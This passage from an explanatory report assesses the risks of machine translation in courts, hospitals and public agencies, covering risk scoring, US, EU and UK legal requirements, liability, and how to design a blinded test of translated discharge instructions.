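Vieira, who ran the UK survey, classifies uses by how much is at stake and how heavily people rely on the machine. A receptionist who points down a corridor while an app says "second door on the left" relies on it very little, while a doctor who has no other way of explaining a diagnosis relies on it completely. Vieira is most worried about uses with high stakes and high reliance, and regards them as a way of coping that no organisation should adopt as a strategy. Uses with high stakes and low reliance can also be risky. Some social workers who doubted an interpreter's ability checked the interpreter's words with an app, although the app was unlikely to be more reliable than a qualified interpreter.

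Vieira adds nine principles. Four describe the content: whether it is stable enough to reuse, how urgently people need it, how many will read or hear it, and whether it has legal value or might acquire it. The other five are conditions for using machine translation:

- Not using it is probably riskier than using it, with privacy taken into account.
- Everyone knows that a machine is translating.
- The people affected agree, as far as possible, and have had a part in the decision.
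- Staff consider whether other methods of communication could reduce the risk.
- The wording is as simple as possible.

Vieira sees very few good reasons for machine-translating text that is stable, reusable, not urgent and legally significant for many people.

The first condition is the most important addition, because the other frameworks mostly rate the translation and not what would happen without it. Vieira rejects the assumptions that avoiding machine translation is always safer and that paid human services are always trustworthy. A fair comparison therefore uses the service that would be available at that hour in that language, not an ideal one. But managers can abuse this argument, because "there is no interpreter" may only mean that nobody has paid for one.

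### Unreviewed translation in court business

Writing for the National Center for State Courts, a US organisation that supports state courts, Spulak rules out machine translation in the courtroom and for legal or procedural information anywhere. Filings, forms and information leaflets can start as machine drafts, but a professional legal translator has to review them. That leaves three uses without review, all brief and outside the courtroom:

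- giving directions inside the building
- collecting information in order to refer someone to another service
- getting a broad idea of someone's situation, to find out what help they need

Even this short list is more permissive than some official US guidance. Spulak quotes Justice Department guidance from 2011 that strongly discourages machine translation "even if a disclaimer is added" and tells agencies that use it to have a qualified professional review the result. Digital.gov, a US government website, advises against using unreviewed output except in very limited emergencies, to get the gist of a text before sending the original to a translator. Way, however, called raw output "perfect" for finding key terms and phrases in foreign-language files on computers seized by police or customs officers, though the documents might need full human translation if the case went to court.

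None of the sources supports using unreviewed machine translation in a hearing or in a document that a court user will rely on. They disagree only about short conversations and reading that stays inside the organisation. The Justice Department's guidance is concerned with information that an agency translates for the public, and it would be odd to require a professional reviewer for a sentence like "the toilets are upstairs". The guidance also predates neural systems, although staff still can't check a translation in a language they don't read.

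Spulak's position is more practical, but the third permitted use is hard to reconcile with the rest of the document, which reserves "interactions involving legal rights, legal process, or an individual's situation" for interpreters and bilingual staff. A tenant who explains why she has come to court will soon describe her situation. A court could resolve this by limiting the app to a few fixed questions, such as which language the person speaks and whether they have a hearing today. The list is also based more on reasoning than on experience. Of 11 states that answered a survey by the National Center, only one used any such technology, and it did so for English captions.

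### Five uses rated

A risk matrix is a grid with the severity of harm along one side and its likelihood along the other. In this example, both run from 1 to 4, and the score is their product.

| Score | Severity: the worst realistic result | Likelihood: the chance, per text or exchange, that someone acts on an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A nuisance, over in minutes | Below 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | A loss that someone can repair later | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
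| 3 | A serious loss of health, liberty or rights | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 4 | Death or permanent injury | Above 1 in 10 |

The ratings below are for raw machine translation in a language with moderate support. They are illustrative guesses, as any organisation's ratings would be before testing.

| Use | Severity × likelihood | Without machine translation | Provisional decision |
|---|---|---|---|
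| Directions to a courthouse toilet | 1 × 2 = 2 | Pointing, signs | Allow |
| Consent form for an operation | 3 × 3 = 9 | One professional translation, reused for years | Refuse |
| Discharge instructions | 4 × 3 = 12 | An interpreter now, a written version in two days | No raw output; test it as a draft for human review |
| First reading of seized emails | 3 × 3 = 9 | Nobody reads most of them | Allow for sorting only |
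| Text message to an emergency line | 4 × 4 = 16 | An interpreter by phone, or nothing | Test urgently; keep interpreters as the main route |

**Directions.** When the destination is harmless, the severity is low because a visitor who goes the wrong way can come back and ask again, and the reliance is low because the clerk can point. Someone who goes to the wrong courtroom may miss a hearing and lose the case, so asking the way to a courtroom has a severity of 3 and a score of 6. Spulak warns courts about the same distinction.

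All the frameworks lead to the same answer for the consent form. The text rarely changes and isn't needed urgently, many patients will sign it, and it has legal force. If a professional translation cost £200 and 400 patients signed the form, the hospital would pay 50p per patient to remove most of the risk.

Discharge instructions score higher because a wrong dose can kill, and the patient will be following them at home. One professional translation can't cover the free-text lines, which differ for every patient. An interpreter can explain the main points before the patient leaves, so a two-day wait for the written translation is inconvenient but doesn't justify handing out raw machine translation.

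**Seized emails.** Investigators who sort emails with raw machine translation can wrongly dismiss an important one, and nobody may ever open it again. If they wrongly mark a harmless email as suspicious, a human translator will read it next and correct them. Way's argument for a raw first reading applies only to the emails marked as suspicious. The investigators could have a translator read a random sample of the dismissed emails to see how much they are missing. They also need to label each translation as raw so that it doesn't end up in the case file, as Griebel's loan contract did.

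The emergency text has the highest risk score of the five uses, but also one of the better arguments for machine translation. The description should split it into two uses. Someone who can speak has a safer option, because the operator can bring in an interpreter by phone, but someone hiding from an attacker can't speak and may get no help without the software. Pym describes a similar choice over a warning that a bushfire is close and that it is too late to leave. With little time, Pym might accept a machine translation with clumsy forms of "you", because a late warning is worse than an awkward one. That argument supports accepting a rough translation but not using untested software, since the emergency service has plenty of time to test it beforehand.

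The consent form and the seized emails both score 9, but the decisions are opposite because of the third column, which shows what would happen without machine translation. A matrix score measures only the danger of a use, so an organisation that refuses every use above a fixed score will sometimes choose a more dangerous alternative.

### When a simple exchange turns into a serious one

A risk rating applies to a particular use, but the use can change during a conversation. Suppose a man at a court's front desk asks through a translation app where the toilet is. The clerk tells him, and he understands. He then shows the clerk a letter and asks which floor he needs. Next he asks whether he can still file his reply, because the deadline in the letter was yesterday. Within two minutes, he and the same clerk have gone from using the app for a question with a risk score of 2 to using it for legal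 advice about a missed deadline.

Spulak and Vieira both describe this drift. In Vieira's research, staff began with small talk or directions and then found that the conversation had become part of the patient's care. They then had to decide whether to carry on or wait for an interpreter. Sometimes the interpreter had just left. Vieira mentions a parent who feels able to ask the paediatrician questions only after the telephone interpreter, booked weeks in advance, has hung up.

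People understandably carry on using the app because each question is only slightly harder than the last, the app has worked so far, and stopping would delay someone who is already anxious. The app also translates a question about a deadline as readily as one about a toilet, and nothing on the screen marks the change of subject.

Spulak wants courts to train staff to recognise the shift and to write criteria for it into their policies, but doesn't supply any. A list of topics would probably work better than an instruction to stop when the conversation gets "complex", because a clerk can recognise a topic without judging its difficulty. A court might list any date or deadline, any document with the person's name on it, any payment, and any question that begins "should I" or "can I still". A hospital might list medicines, symptoms, allergies, consent and test results. Staff also need somewhere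 to send the person when they stop, because the rule is useless if no interpreter is available. The description should therefore record where such conversations usually lead as well as how they begin. If half of the people who ask for directions go on to ask about their case, the court should rate the risk of the whole conversation.

The way written text is used changes more slowly. A doctor may type a patient's words into an app and put the English translation into the medical record. Two years later, a colleague may prescribe from that entry because it looks like any other. Vieira's advice implies keeping the original words beside the translation, with a note that the translation was produced by a machine.

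### How far to trust the scores

The numbers being multiplied are opinions, so the score is less objective than it looks. A second assessor might think that the worst realistic result of an error in the discharge instructions is a serious but treatable relapse, and that errors are a little rarer. The score would then fall from 4 × 3 = 12 to 3 × 2 = 6. If the hospital requires human review for any score above 8, the choice of assessor determines whether the translation is reviewed.

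The bands can also give nearly identical risks different scores. With a severity of 4, an error rate of 1 in 101 scores 8 and a rate of 1 in 99 scores 12. Very different risks can get the same score. A use in which 1 text in 200 leads someone to act on a potentially fatal error scores 8 (4 × 2), and so does one in which 1 text in 5 leads someone to miss an appointment (2 × 4). Over 1,000 texts, the first produces 5 potentially fatal mistakes and the second produces 200 missed appointments. The score also leaves out how many people see each text, which has to be considered separately.

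Past accidents are little help in estimating likelihood. Ottmann and Canfora found severe harm from translation errors to be extremely rare, and its causes can be hard to separate. In one of their examples, a 2016 drug trial in Rennes, one volunteer died and four suffered severe brain injuries. They attribute this partly to a reference document that contained mistranslations and copying errors. The passage they quote from the official report says these errors made the document ambiguous and hard to understand, but it doesn't show that a mistranslation caused the overdose.

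Pym's deeper objection is that risk is "a creation of human minds" and is not really in the numbers. Translators feel that a sentence might go wrong, and that feeling can only sometimes be expressed as a number. Pym also objects to the ISO definition, which measures risk as departure from a fixed expectation, because most sentences have no single ideal translation. This is convincing for the tone of a bushfire warning, but much less so for a dose, where 5 mg is right and 50 mg is wrong. Pym concedes that numbers can give people more confidence in a decision. Griebel compares the risks of legal translation to a Rubik's Cube, because turning one face moves all the others. Griebel did not score these risks but called scoring them an urgent next step.

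The scores are still useful if people treat them as a record of their reasoning. Two people should rate each use separately and write a sentence explaining each number. A clinician or lawyer can best judge severity, while someone who knows the language and its speakers can best judge how people really write and what they would misunderstand. Any use with a severity of 4 should get a proper test or a qualified reviewer whatever its likelihood, so that no one approves it unchecked because they guessed the likelihood was low.

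It also helps to change each number by one and see whether the decision changes. Saving 50p per patient wouldn't justify the risk for the consent form even at 3 × 2 = 6, so that decision stays the same. The decision on the discharge instructions might change, because the case for reviewing every page depends heavily on how often the system gets a medicine wrong in Armenian, which the hospital doesn't yet know.

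## Finding out what the law requires

It makes sense to look up the law before testing anything. The hospital with the Armenian discharge instructions doesn't know how often its system gets a medicine wrong, but in the United States a federal rule requires a translator to check each page whatever the error rate. Sometimes the law makes a test pointless, as with Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board, which treats machine-translated documents as non-compliant however good they are.

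Legal summaries also go out of date quickly. Several US departments rewrote or withdrew their language rules between July 2025 and July 2026.

### US health care

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health reform, bans discrimination in health programmes, including on the basis of national origin. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued its current regulations under that section in 2024. They bind HHS, the insurance marketplaces that the Act created and anyone in health care who receives federal money. According to *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557* (Youdelman and de Kervor, 2025), that includes virtually every organisation in the US health system.

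The regulation on language is 45 CFR 92.201. eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, from the government's online edition of its regulations, gives the text as of 20 July 2026. Under paragraph (c)(3), a qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of these situations:

- The text is "critical to the rights, benefits, or meaningful access" of a person with limited English.
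- Accuracy is essential.
- The original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Any one of the three conditions is enough to require a translator's review, however good the system is. A hospital that tested its system on 10,000 discharge instructions and found no errors would still have to send the next one to a translator. Testing can still help the hospital choose the system whose output needs the least correction.

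*Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights to health organisations, sets out who counts as a qualified translator. Translators must have demonstrated proficiency in writing and understanding both languages. They must also translate accurately and impartially, use any specialist vocabulary correctly, and follow translators' ethical principles, including confidentiality. The definition names no exam or certificate, so each hospital has to decide what proof to accept. The Office for Civil Rights, which enforces the regulations, warns that an employee's own claim to be proficient isn't enough. A nurse whom the hospital has formally approved to speak to patients in Armenian doesn't automatically qualify either, because that approval doesn't cover writing.

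Paragraph (b) also requires language help to be free, accurate and timely, and to protect the patient's privacy. A nurse who pastes names and diagnoses into a public translation website may therefore break the rule, even if a translator later corrects every word.

### What the health rule leaves unclear

The regulation does not define "when accuracy is essential". Read strictly, the phrase covers nearly everything in a hospital, since a wrong room number can make a patient miss an appointment. The Office for Civil Rights reads it less strictly. In its letter, the office accepts that some documents carry less risk and can go out without review, but asks hospitals to warn patients that such translations may contain errors. A notice about visiting hours probably qualifies, but a cafeteria menu might not, because a mistranslated allergen could harm a patient.

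That approach is hard to reconcile with paragraph (c)(2), which requires a qualified translator whenever the regulations require a translation. A cautious hospital would use unreviewed output only for texts it has no legal duty to translate.

The law on emergencies is also uncertain. The regulation lets an unqualified adult or a child interpret temporarily when someone is in immediate danger, but it has no such exception for software. Under the letter, though, an ambulance crew with no other language help may reasonably use machine translation while someone finds a qualified interpreter, as long as a qualified translator checks the output as soon as practicable. The letter isn't binding, and it dates from December 2024, before the change of administration. Few people would want the crew to stop using machine translation, but nobody can check a translation afterwards unless the app saved it,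 so the ambulance service needs to arrange in advance for translations to be saved.

How the rule applies to speech is less clear. The letter describes machine translation as "text based", whereas Youdelman and de Kervor include speech. This makes little practical difference for a planned conversation, because paragraph (c)(1) requires a hospital to offer a qualified interpreter whenever interpretation is required, and nobody can review a spoken sentence before the patient hears it.

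Finally, the rule sets no standard for the review. A translator who spends two minutes on each page might satisfy the rule's wording, even though a quick bilingual check is a weak safeguard.

### Whether the health rule is still in force

In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulations (*Tennessee v. Kennedy*). On 1 June 2026, HHS told health organisations that the ruling had removed only the provisions on gender identity, and that HHS would still enforce the protections against national-origin discrimination.

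A more important change came on 23 July 2026, three days after the date of the eCFR text, when HHS removed "disparate impact" from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Title VI is an older law that bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. A policy has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than others, even unintentionally. HHS will now use Title VI only against intentional discrimination, although it will still consider statistics as evidence of intent. This matters a great deal for language cases because hospitals rarely give bad translations on purpose. Youdelman and de Kervor wrote in December 2025 that both laws covered unintentional discrimination, but HHS's Title VI rules no longer do.

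HHS's announcement does not mention any change to 45 CFR 92.201. As written, the regulation requires a qualified translator to review the page, regardless of the hospital's intent. However, Section 1557 takes its ban on national-origin discrimination from Title VI, so a hospital facing a complaint may argue that Section 1557 now reaches no further than Title VI. Until a court accepts that argument or HHS rewrites the regulation, a hospital should treat the review as compulsory.

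### One discharge leaflet

The Armenian discharge instructions meet all three conditions. A wrong dose could kill, the names of medicines are technical, and a patient who can't understand the instructions has no meaningful access to the care they describe. The hospital can't give the patient raw machine translation, but it can use the software to produce a draft for a qualified translator.

The decision on review therefore no longer depends on who rates the risk, because review is compulsory whatever score an assessor gives.

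Following the rule still takes time. An ordinary discharge isn't the kind of emergency the letter describes, so the hospital still needs an interpreter to go through the page before the patient leaves, and must provide the reviewed translation afterwards. The hospital could shorten the wait by having a translator prepare the fixed parts of the template once. The translator would then review only the nurse's free-text lines for each patient, although those lines contain the medicines and need the most care.

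Discharge papers must also come with a notice that free language help is available, in English and at least the 15 languages most common among people with limited English in that state. If Armenian isn't one of them, the patient may not be able to read the notice either.

### US federal agencies

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The memo covers AI that agencies use and AI that others use on their behalf, so an agency can't avoid it by hiring a contractor. It excludes national security systems, and it doesn't bind states, cities or private hospitals, so it doesn't apply to the Ohio emergency line. A hospital run by the Indian Health Service, which is part of HHS, has to follow both the memo and the health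 rule.

The main duties apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, someone's rights, safety or access to services. OMB's list of uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact includes translation when responses are legally binding, or when it is for an interaction that "directly informs an agency decision or action". Translating an interview about disability benefits clearly qualifies, but translating a national park's opening hours doesn't.

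An agency can rebut the presumption if an official explains in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why a use doesn't meet the definition. The agency must also publish a summary. In a footnote, OMB accepts that AI can be one step in a listed process without being a principal basis for the result. An agency usually has a weak argument if it relies on this footnote to say that its officers decide on the whole file, of which the translation is only a part. An officer who can't read Dari has no other version of what a Dari-speaking applicant said. OMB also notes that a use can be high-impact even when a human oversees the decision.

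Still, agencies do look for ways to avoid the category. Hiring is also on OMB's list, but in August 2026 the government's personnel agency advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably doesn't need the extra risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). That advice also suggests that the category was still in use. The White House list of OMB memoranda, which runs to 24 June 2026, shows no replacement for M-25-21. This is only moderate evidence that the memo remains in force, because the list also keeps rescinded memos.

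For a high-impact use, the agency has these duties:

| Duty | What it involves for a translation tool |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Test under conditions that reflect real use. Without access to the model, send it texts and examine the output, or give the vendor test material and obtain the results |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, the costs, the expected benefit compared with the existing process, and the effects on people's rights of using the tool and of not using it |
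| Independent review | Have someone in the agency who did not work on the tool examine the assessment, then have a named official sign to accept the risk |
| Monitoring | Keep testing, with periodic human review, and watch for changes in the software or in how staff use it |
| Training and oversight | Train staff on this particular tool and, where practicable, provide a fail-safe, such as an interpreter to switch to |
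| Appeal | Where appropriate, give people a timely human review and a chance to contest harmful results |
| Feedback | Where appropriate, let users and the public report problems |

The testing duty is realistic even for a service like Ohio's, whose staff could have entered Nepali messages and had a Nepali speaker read the results. The appeal duty is harder to fulfil because people can't contest a mistranslation they don't know about. The agency would have to keep the original words and let the person compare them with the translation, probably with a translator's help.

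Agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to put these practices in place. An agency whose tool doesn't comply must now safely stop using the AI function, unless it has a waiver or the use is an exempt pilot.

The chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a specific application by finding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would be an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer can't delegate this decision, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and confirm it every year. The public gets a summary. A shortage of interpreters in a disaster might justify a waiver. A waiver based on the expense of testing would be harder to defend, unless the expense threatened critical operations.

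Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. OMB sets no maximum number of people or months. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable and, where possible, let people opt in or out with enough notice to make an informed choice. The exemption lets agencies learn from real conversations, but a mistranslation does as much harm in a pilot as after launch. The opt-out is of little use if the notice is only in English or the alternative is to wait months for an interpreter.

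An agency must reassess a tool after a "significant modification". OMB defines this as a change to the AI, or to the conditions or context of its use, that alters its impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. A vendor may cause such a change without telling anyone when it replaces the underlying model. Staff can also cause one without any change to the software, for example by using a tool for benefit interviews in Haitian Creole when the agency tested it only on appointment letters in Spanish.

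The translation entry in the list of presumed high-impact uses covers an officer who uses a word processor's translate button to read a claimant's evidence. The list describes what the AI is used for and makes no exception for familiar products. An agency might still argue that the button doesn't count, because OMB's definition of an "AI system" leaves out common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors.

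### The Justice Department's change of approach

In March 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14224 designated English as the official language of the United States and revoked a 2000 order that had told agencies to improve access for people with limited English. In *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (2025), the Attorney General then told all federal agencies that the Department of Justice would rescind its guidance for organisations that receive federal funds and suspend its public materials on language access. A notice on the department's *Limited English Proficiency* (2025) page confirms that it suspended its website, lep.gov.

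The 2011 advice that Spulak quotes to state courts strongly discourages machine translation, but it is part of the approach that the department has abandoned. A court manager may still find the reasoning persuasive but can't present it as current federal policy.

In a memo, the Attorney General asks agencies to consider which services they could lawfully offer only in English. To save costs, the memo encourages agencies to consider "responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine translation", but it doesn't define "responsible" or mention testing or human review. Under the memo, if an agency considers a multilingual service critical to its mission, the translation should be accurate and carry a note that the English version is authoritative. The note may help the agency in a dispute about wording, but it is of little use to someone who can't read the English version.

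M-25-21 still applies to the same agencies. An agency that follows the Attorney General's suggestion for benefit interviews must still complete the impact assessment and test the system before using it.

The department argues that language isn't the same as national origin. In *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), the Supreme Court held that federally funded programmes had to provide language help, but it has since rejected the reading of Title VI behind that decision. The department concludes that Title VI bans only intentional discrimination, but concedes that a language rule can sometimes disguise it.

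The National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, argues in *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* that the order and the memo apply only to federal agencies and leave the duties of funded organisations unchanged. That is right about those two documents, but later rules changed some of those duties. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations in December 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), and HHS did the same with its own in July 2026. Homeland Security also withdrew its 2011 guidance for funded organisations that month (AILA, *DHS Notice of Rescission of 2011 Limited English Proficiency Guidance*, 2026).

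A police force with Justice Department funding therefore faces less risk of a federal complaint about unintentional language discrimination than it did in 2024. A court can still exclude its evidence, as one did in Kansas, because the Justice Department's new policy doesn't change what a prosecutor has to prove about consent.

### The European Union and Britain

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heavier duties on "high-risk" systems, and an annex lists the purposes that qualify. The Act has no general category for translation, but the listed purposes include helping public authorities to examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, and helping judges to research and interpret facts and law. A tool that only translates discharge leaflets serves neither of these purposes.

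Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed purpose if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. A system can qualify if it performs only a preparatory task. Recital 53, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives the example of systems used for "translation of initial documents".

That phrase doesn't cover all translation. The Act doesn't define "initial documents", and a recital helps to interpret the articles but can't override them. Translating a letter to find out which office should handle it looks preparatory, but translating a witness statement that will decide a case doesn't, because one wrong word could change the outcome. A system that profiles people, meaning it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics, doesn't qualify for the exemption.

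The vendor is the first to classify the system, based on the purpose it sells the system for. The maker of a general translation app is unlikely to describe it as a tool for deciding asylum claims. But under Article 25, an organisation that makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose takes on the legal duties of a provider, including those on risk management and technical documentation. An asylum office that adopts a general chatbot for its interviews could take on these duties.

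Under the Act as originally passed, the duties for these listed uses apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. An office should check the date in the current consolidated text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law website, rather than in a summary. Because a test takes months to prepare, the office has good reason to start before either date.

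The British government thinks such systems are best regulated at the point of use, by the regulators already responsible for each field. A hospital therefore has to look at health regulation, data protection law and NHS guidance. The advantage is that a health regulator understands discharge instructions better than a general AI regulator would. However, often one nurse decides alone to use an app, and a regulator can't supervise a use that the hospital doesn't know about.

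### One asylum interview record

Suppose an asylum applicant speaks Dari in an interview, software produces an English record, and an official who knows no Dari decides the claim from that record.

In the United States, this use falls within the translation entry in M-25-21, because the interview directly informs the decision. OMB also lists risk assessments of foreign nationals, including for asylum, so a second entry would apply if officials used the record to prepare such an assessment. The agency would have to test the system on Dari interviews, complete the AI impact assessment, have someone independent review it and give applicants a way to challenge errors. It could run a small pilot first, but applicants may fear that refusing to take part will count against them, so the notice would have to explain in Dari that it won't. The health rule doesn't apply. M-25-21 requires human oversight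 suited to the use but doesn't specifically require a qualified translator to read each record, so the agency would decide whether one is needed.

Under the EU's Act, this translation doesn't seem to count as preparatory, though the office might argue that it does because an official still makes the decision. The record is the main evidence, so a mistranslated date could materially influence the outcome. The exemption would fit better if the software produced only a rough version for scheduling and a qualified translator prepared the record used for the decision. Britain has no equivalent list, so the Home Office would have to justify the practice under its general duties, and an applicant could challenge the record on appeal.

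The leaflet and the record have similar risks, but US rules treat them differently. The hospital must have every leaflet reviewed but has no specific duty to test its system, whereas the asylum agency must test its system but may not have to get every record reviewed. An organisation that wanted to protect people and not only comply would test its system and have every translation reviewed.

### Who answers for an error

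A vendor's disclaimer of accuracy, such as Google's, affects whether the customer can recover money from the vendor, but it doesn't transfer the customer's public duties to the vendor. The health rule requires the hospital, not Google, to obtain the review, and M-25-21 requires an agency official to sign to accept the risk.

An injured patient normally has no contract with the vendor and will probably bring a claim against the hospital. The disclaimer may then count against the hospital as evidence that the vendor had warned it. Youdelman and de Kervor mention a study that identified 35 malpractice and negligence cases linked to a lack of language assistance. Those cases show that hospitals face such claims, but not how a court would treat a machine translation error.

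The translator who reviewed the text may also be blamed. Panezi and O'Shea (2023), in *How can we manage the risks and liabilities associated with legal translation*, argue that the law should treat a translator who chooses to use machine translation differently from one whom a client asks to correct its output. The translator who chooses it exercises professional judgement and typically bears the risk, while the one correcting its output has little control over the tool, short of refusing the job. Their proposals are preliminary and they cite no court ruling that makes this distinction, but it is fair. A hospital that picks a poor system and allows two minutes per page has caused much of the risk itself. If it wants the reviewer to take responsibility for the translation, it should give them the original, enough time and the right to reject the draft and start again.

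Buyers should deal with a disclaimer before signing the contract. OMB recommends that agencies document a system's known limitations, keep monitoring its performance after purchase and prevent vendors from using government data to train commercial products without permission. Buyers of translation software should also ask for results in each language and for notice before the vendor changes the model. A small clinic can't renegotiate Google's standard terms, so it can either choose another supplier or accept that the vendor will probably pay nothing if a translation harms someone, and include that cost when comparing the app with an interpreter.

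## Designing a test on the organisation's own texts

A hospital that accepts a vendor's disclaimer can't look up how much risk it is taking on. A study from another hospital covers only that hospital's system, languages and templates. To measure its own risk, the hospital has to run the system on a sample of its own texts and have people who know both languages grade the translations.

Seattle Children's Hospital tested machine translation on its own texts, and the team published nearly every choice it made, so its study is a useful example. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared machine and professional translations of 34 real discharge instructions in four languages. The machine translations came close to the professional ones in Spanish but were much worse in Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese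 and Somali. The method is still useful, although the results are for one system, Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, on texts from 2023 and 2024, and today's best systems are probably better.

### Settling which system to test

The Seattle team first compared two Microsoft products, Azure AI Translator (a neural machine translation system) and a large language model, on two discharge instructions per language. The language services staff preferred the neural system, and so did the hospital's informatics leaders, who worried that a language model would invent content. Two texts per language are too few to separate two decent systems, though they can expose a very poor one. A hospital choosing today would do better to run the whole test on both systems, although each extra system means another version of every text to grade.

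The team also tried to adapt the system by giving it professionally translated leaflets from the hospital: 1,917 in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Simplified Chinese. The vendor didn't offer this for Somali. Certified bilingual staff then compared the adapted and standard versions without knowing which was which, and found that only the Vietnamese had improved. The team therefore tested the adapted version for Vietnamese and the standard version for the other languages.

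Changing any setting, including the model version, the glossary or the wording of a prompt, creates a different system to test. The hospital should record the settings and keep them fixed until grading ends. It also has to keep the test texts out of the material it uses to adapt the system or improve the prompt, because a system tuned on a text will translate that text better than new ones.

### Choosing the texts

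Martos and colleagues used instructions that the hospital had really issued, each at least 75 words long. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) instead used four model texts of 65 to 109 words, which an emergency doctor adapted from real instructions and colleagues then refined. Model texts avoid privacy problems and let the team control the difficulty. But several doctors had polished these, whereas real free-text instructions can contain typing and dictation errors, missing information and needlessly complicated medical terms, all of which a system has to handle.

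The Seattle team selected its texts by going through the instructions in order, skipping any diagnosis it already had, until it had enough material. This kept one popular template from dominating the sample. The sample contained 22 medical and 12 surgical instructions, with a median length of 243 words and a maximum of 1,177. However, an instruction the hospital issues every day counts the same as one it issues once a year, so the error rate in the sample isn't an estimate of the error rate among patients.

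A random sample does give that estimate. For *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026) drew 100 free-text instructions at random from those a Boston emergency department issued in the second half of 2024. But a random sample may contain very few of the most dangerous texts. A hospital can therefore draw a random sample to measure the rate, add a separate set of high-risk texts, such as medication changes, and report the two results separately.

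The Seattle test left out the sections that the hospital's software fills in, such as the time of the follow-up visit and the contact details. A hospital that plans to machine-translate the whole page should test the whole page, since one wrong digit in a date or phone number can matter more than a clumsy paragraph. The team also removed identifying details, which protects privacy. But machine translation can also get names wrong, as it did with the surname Noël in Griebel's Swiss example, so it is worth adding invented names before the test.

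### Choosing the languages and the comparison

The hospital tested the four languages, other than English, that its families used most. It had to treat each language as a separate test because the machine's performance varied widely between them. On the scale for severity of errors, the machine scored an average of 0.95 points below the professionals across all four languages, but the gap was 0.03 in Spanish and 2.05 in Somali. The pooled average therefore overstates the risk for Spanish-speaking families and seriously understates it for Somali-speaking ones.

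Starting with the most common languages is reasonable, but the hospital still won't know how well the system translates Armenian, and Martos and colleagues say that their results don't carry over to languages they did not test. The instructions to graders should also name the variety and the script. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) looked at an evaluation of English translated into Egyptian Arabic and found that about 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. The human graders had been told to score the wrong variety as zero, and they did. Without that instruction, they might well have passed text in the wrong kind of Arabic, which was the problem on the Ohio emergency line.

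In Seattle, an outside company's professional translators translated the same 34 instructions for comparison. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Carreras Tartak and colleagues included a human translation, which saves money but leaves no baseline for checking how strict the graders are. The Seattle graders found a clinically impactful error in 20 of the 34 professional Chinese translations. The company's Chinese work may have been poor, or the Chinese graders may have been strict. Without the professional versions, the hospital would have blamed the machine for every error the graders marked in its Chinese translations.

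That result also means that showing a machine is "as good as a human" does not by itself show that it is safe to use. In *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, a guide for medical researchers, Axelsson (2025) points out that matching a standard is informative only when the standard itself is good. A machine that matched the Chinese professionals would still have made a clinically impactful error in more than half of the instructions. The hospital therefore needs to set an absolute limit on errors as well as compare the machine with human translators.

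Axelsson also warns that standards can fall gradually. Suppose a vendor updates its model each year and the hospital checks only that each version is less than 0.2 points worse than the last. Three updates that each lose 0.19 points would all pass, but the system would then be 0.57 points worse than it was at the start. The hospital should compare each new version with the professional translation rather than with the previous version.

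### Grading without knowing who translated

The team split each instruction into sections of roughly 30 to 80 words, breaking where the sense allowed, for a total of 148 sections. The grader saw the complete English instruction, then each English section beside one translation, with no indication of who or what had translated it.

Two professional translators graded each language, and neither had translated any of the texts. They first graded six practice sets and discussed where their marks differed, then split the work about evenly. The same person graded both the machine's and the professional's version of each instruction, so a strict grader was equally strict with both. The two versions were not graded one straight after the other.

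Blinding is never perfect because machine translations have recognisable patterns, and Martos and colleagues admit that graders may have noticed them. A hospital could ask its graders at the end to guess which versions came from a machine. If they are nearly always right, their marks deserve less trust.

Graders used four scales, each from 1 (worst) to 5 (best):

- **Fluency:** grammar, vocabulary, clarity and flow.
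- **Adequacy:** whether the translation is accurate, complete and appropriate for the context.
- **Meaning:** whether the substance of the original survives, including its connotations.
- **Severity:** what the errors would probably do to the patient's care.

*Machine or Human?* (Chen, Acosta and Barry, 2017), which tested a translation app on diabetes leaflets, used similar scales. It scored adequacy by the share of the information conveyed, with a 2 for 25%, a 3 for 50% and a 4 for 75%. Defining scores this way helps graders use them in the same way.

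Severity matters most to a hospital. The team counted any score from 1 to 3 as a clinically impactful error. These are the examples it published, slightly shortened:

| Score | Effect | Original | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harms the patient | Feeling unwell: take the rescue and controller medicines | Feeling unwell (the medicines are missing) |
| 1 | Harms the patient | Check the position of the nasogastric tube (a feeding tube through the nose) | Check the position of the test tube |
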